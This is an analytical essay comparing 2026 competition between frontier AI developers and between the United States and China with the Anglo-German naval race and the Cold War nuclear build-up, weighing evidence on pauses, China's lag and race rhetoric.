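In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had instead proposed a standards body to test frontier models from the whole industry. Siegler reports that other AI leaders endorsed the plan. A common test could slow every company equally. If it delayed each model's release by four weeks, no company would fall behind its rivals. But the companies could still train their next models during those weeks, so the test would delay releases more than research.

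No Chinese company signed the accord, and Chinese developers kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and by late October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the highest-scoring Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot may not have been responding to the American pauses, since it would have started work on these models before OpenAI announced the pauses. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a long American slowdown might eventually slow them too.

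China is central to the disagreement about what should happen next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, so even under this much more cautious plan, China's progress would determine the minimum speed of American development.

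Some employees have gone further than their chief executives. The Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported on 24 November that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

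Keeping models internal would make competition harder to observe without necessarily slowing it down. Each company could stop releasing models but keep using its best one to build a better one, and its rivals would have little idea how far ahead it was. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases.

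### Rivals who copy each other's caution

Competition may also spread precautions. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people have done this, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

This is his own account of his strategy, and he names no company that changed its mind. It would also be hard to show that a company had copied Anthropic rather than acted on the same worries. The accord, for instance, encourages the whole industry to take steps similar to the outside evaluation Anthropic had adopted.

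Amodei also writes that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is more persuasive than most statements about rivalry because it doesn't flatter him. His company asks others to slow down, yet he is saying that its own success has made them go faster. He doesn't estimate by how much.

### Convenient explanations and missing cases

Executives often benefit from blaming a rival. They can cite a threat from a competitor to help persuade investors to pay for another data centre or staff to work through a weekend, and to excuse shorter testing. They can also cite a threat from China to argue against regulation.

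But executives have reasons to deny that they are reacting to rivals, because doing so can look like panic. Pichai distanced himself from Google's code red, and Simo denied that OpenAI's code red had set the date for GPT-5.2. Public statements may exaggerate the influence of rivals in some cases and hide it in others. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that, from a commercial perspective, "competition drives progress". OpenAI presented this as a benefit and gave no figure for how much slower progress would be without competition.

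The cases that reach the press are also an unusual sample. Segreto counted 67 flagship launches, and each gave six other companies a chance to change their plans, for a total of 402 chances. Only a handful of publicly known changes had a rival as the stated reason. Companies must have made many more changes in private, but they must also have ignored many launches, and newspapers rarely report that a company didn't change its plans.

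Siegler reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon said publicly that they were comfortable with others leading in frontier AI. Both companies are large investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they can profit whichever of the two wins, but both still had teams trying to build their own frontier models.

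## How the AI race compares with military arms races

The two most famous arms races of the twentieth century, in battleships and nuclear weapons, both slowed over time. The rivals reacted to one another, but domestic politics also drove much of the building. So even if competition over AI is an arms race, that alone is no reason to expect AI to keep accelerating.

### Battleships

Germany's Navy Laws of 1898 and 1900 began a huge expansion of its fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones, so that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal world power, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every existing battleship, so both countries had to start building their battleship fleets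 again almost from nothing.

Yearly figures from History Learning Site give these running totals of dreadnought battleships.

| End of year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 4 | 0 |
| 1908 | 6 | 4 |
| 1909 | 8 | 7 |
| 1910 | 11 | 8 |
| 1911 | 16 | 11 |
| 1912 | 19 | 13 |
| 1913 | 26 | 16 |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 |

The British total doubled between 1907 and 1909 and again by 1911, but had not doubled again by 1914. The German total took two years to go from 4 to 8 and three more to reach 16. Growth in the number of ships therefore did not speed up, although the fleets' strength grew faster than their numbers because later ships carried heavier guns.

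The clearest reaction to a rival came in 1909, when British ministers ordered eight capital ships instead of four after a public outcry. They had feared that Germany was building faster than it admitted, but Germany turned out not to have sped up.

Much of Germany's naval building had domestic causes. In 1898 Tirpitz helped set up the Navy League, which campaigned for parliament to fund the fleet, and the Navy Laws fixed construction years ahead. But Germany enlarged the programme in 1906, 1908 and 1912, so it was also taking Britain into account.

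In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin for talks. Britain wanted a smaller German fleet, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war. The talks failed. Germany then gave priority to its army, and by 1914 it still had fewer than two dreadnoughts for every three British ones. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* describes the race as one of many causes of the First World War, but not the main one.

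### Nuclear weapons

The nuclear build-up lasted much longer. These rounded estimates of each side's warheads come from Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, who spent decades tracking nuclear arsenals.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |
| 1975 | 27,500 | 19,100 |
| 1985 | 23,400 | 39,200 |

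The American nuclear stockpile doubled about every 20 months during the 1950s, then grew by only two thirds between 1960 and 1965. The Soviet stockpile doubled every 20 months in the late 1950s, every two and a half years in the early 1960s and every six years between 1965 and 1975, then took almost ten years to double again. From 1965 to 1985 the American total fell by a quarter while the Soviet total rose more than sixfold, so the two sides were not simply matching each other's numbers.

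The United States and the Soviet Union tried to match each other's inventions, such as cruise missiles. But Soviet decisions about weapons also reflected the priorities of the Communist Party and the interests of the defence industry, according to The Black Vault's summary of declassified interviews.

Countries in military arms races sometimes reacted to an opponent they had greatly overestimated. In the late 1950s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), leading American experts believed that they were in a desperate race and that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the US government on nuclear war, later wrote that in 1961 the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles, while the United States had about forty. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara,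 admitted that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning.

Soviet leaders were frightened too. In a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when his officers asked him to push a button, and he checked that it was only an exercise. The story comes from a study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officials, in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). According to History News Network, the study found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Soviet fear of an American first strike.

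The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their missiles in 1972, to abolish a whole class in 1987 and to make deep cuts in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Unlike the naval race, their arms race ended partly through treaties. Each side could check that the other was complying because missiles are large and easy to count.

### Companies and Gray's definition

AI companies meet two of the four conditions in Gray's definition of an arms race, because they compete over the quality of their models and that quality is rising fast. They meet a third, mutual antagonism, only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic know they are rivals, but both have taken investment from Microsoft and Amazon, and both companies' leaders have asked for a slowdown that includes their competitors.

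The companies don't meet the remaining condition, that each side shapes its armed forces to fight or deter the other's. A better model from OpenAI may draw customers away from Anthropic, but it doesn't threaten Anthropic with attack. The nearest equivalents are the company policies that allow weaker precautions if a rival drops its own, and the "code reds" that move staff from one product to another.

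The economist Diane Coyle, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), describes the leading AI companies as competing for market share in something close to a zero-sum game. She thinks it is tempting but misleading to assume that countries compete in the same way.

Even for companies, "zero-sum" may be too strong a term while the market is growing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues have both been growing rapidly, so both companies can gain at once. By contrast, Britain felt less safe with every ship Germany added.

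### The United States and China

Gray's definition fits the two governments better. American officials describe the relationship as antagonistic. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance its goal. According to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), Vice President Vance has warned that Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if they paused to deal with safety.

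In 2017 China announced that it aimed to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its officials mostly talk about modernising the economy, and its formal statements on military AI call for rules to prevent an arms race, according to MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, which summarises work by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that China's public behaviour does not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

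Public statements may not reveal what a government is planning. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who oppose AI arms control, argue that China favours arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States complies. If American officials agree, a Chinese offer to slow down will not reassure them.

The United States and China also shape their armed forces with AI and each other in mind. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, ordered the military to build AI into various systems and said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". In its 2019 defence white paper, China said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and criticised the United States for seeking absolute military superiority.

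Military spending on AI fits the definition less well. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre used a test by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which military budgets normally grow by 4–5% a year after inflation but by more than 10%, and sometimes 20–25%, during an arms race. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described the two countries as being in an "adoption competition".

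Spending on AI can grow quickly even if it is a small share of the military budget. If the share rose from 0.7% to 1% over five years while the whole budget only kept up with inflation, spending on AI would grow by about 7% a year, faster than normal but slower than in Wallace's arms races. However, both shares are rough estimates, and Wallace's test applies to a country's entire military budget.

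Private companies spend far more. The historian Niall Ferguson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), expects the AI race to need up to $9 trillion of investment over five years. That is up to $1.8 trillion a year on average, about two and a half times the American defence budget of 2020. But as Scharre points out, most private investment in AI does not pay for weapons.

Export controls are also mixed evidence. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow it down, which is more hostile than anything OpenAI does to Anthropic. But it has repeatedly loosened the rules, for instance by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected chips to decide a struggle for survival would probably not sell them to its opponent. Supporters reply that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American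 technology.

### How far behind is China?

Estimates of how far China lagged behind the US in 2026 seem to conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at a record low of 6% in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state-owned China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

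By late November the outlook had reversed. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's. In early December the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap between the two countries had grown from 4 points in January to 18.

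Part of the contradiction comes from the tests. If an American model scores 98% on an easy test and a Chinese model scores 95%, the gap is about 3%, even if the Chinese developer would need a year to close it. Artificial Analysis also made its index harder in October, which accounts for some of the change since January. But the gap probably did widen, since the best American score rose by 7 points in a little over a month and the best Chinese score rose by 1.

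A lag of nine months would still be well within the range Epoch AI has found since 2023. There are many such estimates, and James Lewis of CEPA complains that an "artful selection" of statistics can support any story about who is ahead, whereas in earlier arms races one could count the ships or missiles.

Overreaction could be more likely in the AI race than in a military arms race, because rivals can't easily judge the abilities of a model that a company keeps to itself. Missiles are much easier to count, yet the United States badly misjudged how many the Soviet Union had.

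### Why the label might fit

People who take the comparison with arms races seriously worry most about a decisive advantage. A superintelligent AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence with no gaps, leaving the rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A state that believed this would have a strong reason to build such an AI first, or to attack before its rival could build one.

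*Triple Risk* reviews this argument and gives reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear-armed state that bombed another's data centres would risk its own destruction. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligence. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on both sides and includes the view that advanced AI would mainly give more people destructive abilities.

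The missile gap shows that an unjustified fear can start a build-up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing ever larger sums in AI because it could amplify a state's power. A paper on OpenAI's website suggests that the closest historical parallel may be the start of the Cold War, when several powerful technologies appeared at once.

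Ferguson sees one race between a handful of companies and another between the superpowers. He thinks an arms-control agreement between the superpowers would also make the companies less ruthless. If he is right, some of the pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the rivalry between the United States and China, and a truce between the two companies would not remove it.

### Objections and replies

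Law professors Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. Verity Harding, who edited a collection of essays on the subject at Cambridge, makes the same point in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. This is a good objection to politicians' promises to win the race once and for all, as the United States won the race to the Moon. It doesn't count against the claim that two sides are building up in response to each other, because the naval and nuclear arms races had no finish line either.

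Self-improving AI might give the race a finish line, because the first country to have it could keep extending its lead. Arbel and Tokson doubt this. They expect diminishing returns, and shortages of hardware and electricity that would let others catch up. They wrote in May 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's pace of improving its models had roughly doubled, probably because of AI. That finding makes a lasting lead more plausible, but it doesn't show that the returns will keep growing.

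Another objection is that knowledge about AI spreads to rivals. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release proved that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek had one of its own four months later. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too, rather than widen its lead.

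Leaks didn't prevent the nuclear arms race, though. Soviet spies stole American designs, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb only four years after the United States. Leaks make a lead less valuable, so they should weaken the motive to race, as they do in Gan's model. But if every advance by the leader helps its followers, competition speeds up the followers even when nobody is trying harder. Some knowledge leaks slowly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that countries have kept decades-long leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips.

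Economists object to the comparison because countries gain from trading with each other. Coyle notes that about two thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and that AI depends on chips, energy equipment and networks whose parts come from many countries. A country can therefore benefit from another's progress. Trade makes an arms race more costly, but it does not make one impossible. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners while they were building dreadnoughts.

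The last common objection is that AI isn't a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which changed whole economies. His figures show how much such technologies can matter to military power. By 1900 Europe produced 62% of the world's manufactured goods, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Governments could therefore have good military reasons to compete over a technology that is mostly civilian. But they would be competing to adopt it widely, which a country can do without having the most capable model.

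Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, argue that the arms-race metaphor distorts how AI develops, and propose "geopolitical innovation race" instead. Their research group, PEASEC, says that governments mix economic and security interests with a desire for status, and rarely use opportunities to cooperate. The term describes the relationship between the United States and China well and, unlike a purely commercial label, allows for the possibility that it will turn into an arms race.

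### Whether the label creates the race

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race existed. Such talk could make governments less willing to discuss safety with one another and could persuade them to start racing. Arbel and Tokson describe how a race might start this way. One country invests more because it believes it is in a race, the other sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right.

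The missile gap fits the first part of this pattern, because the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles contributed to a real American build-up. Talk of an AI race may have changed what governments do, or only how they justify it.

There is some evidence from the United States that competition with China affects AI regulation. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that". According to Ferguson, he signed a weaker version on 2 June.

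Race talk may not have been the real cause of the order's delay. Ferguson, citing Politico, attributes the delay to opposition from David Sacks, who used to run the administration's AI policy. Sacks and the companies might have opposed the order just as strongly if China had no AI industry. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in the institute's *The A.I. Cold War* that people use the idea of an arms race to win government support for the technology industry and to avoid safety scrutiny. If she is right, people use the label partly to get policies they already wanted.

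The argument that the US must beat China in AI sometimes fails to sway policy. Lobbyists told Congress that a ban on state AI laws was important for beating China, and one group ran advertisements supporting the ban, but the campaign failed. The US administration talks of winning the race but has let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

Evidence about spending is harder to find because American companies were already investing heavily in AI for commercial reasons. Their budgets don't show how much they would have spent without the talk about China. Writing about earlier arms races in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the war historian Lawrence Freedman similarly argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real external threats do.

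If American talk of a race were a self-fulfilling prophecy, China should by now be racing in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people linked to the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. If he is right that China isn't in such a race, years of American talk have not yet provoked one. They may still do so, or China may be responding in secret. Researchers could look for a response by comparing Chinese spending plans and chip purchases just before and just after major American announcements, such as the Action Plan of July 2025.

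### Smaller wars

Militaries can learn from using AI on the battlefield without a direct conflict between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes smaller wars as laboratories for military AI and gives Ukraine as the clearest example. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets in the last part of their flight. The war has cut the time it takes to develop such systems from years to months.

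In Ukraine, each side faces an enemy that adapts to its inventions. When one side jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the other has a reason to build a drone that can find its target on its own. This is closer to the arms race between foxes and rabbits that Dawkins and Krebs described than to anything that happens between OpenAI and Anthropic.

The lessons also spread to other countries and armed groups. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia also uses Iranian designs, and Iran has passed improved systems to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Other armies have moved money into autonomous weapons and defences against drones. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, suggests that such spending could soon allow more countries to compete in AI. In Richardson's equations,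 adding rivals can set off an arms race even if any two of the countries would be stable on their own.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats it as nearly certain that small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. It is much less confident that this makes war between great powers more likely, partly because cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers. The effect on frontier developers is also uncertain. A Lancet drone needs a small program that can recognise a tank without an internet connection, so rapid competition in drones may do little to speed up the next model from OpenAI or Anthropic.
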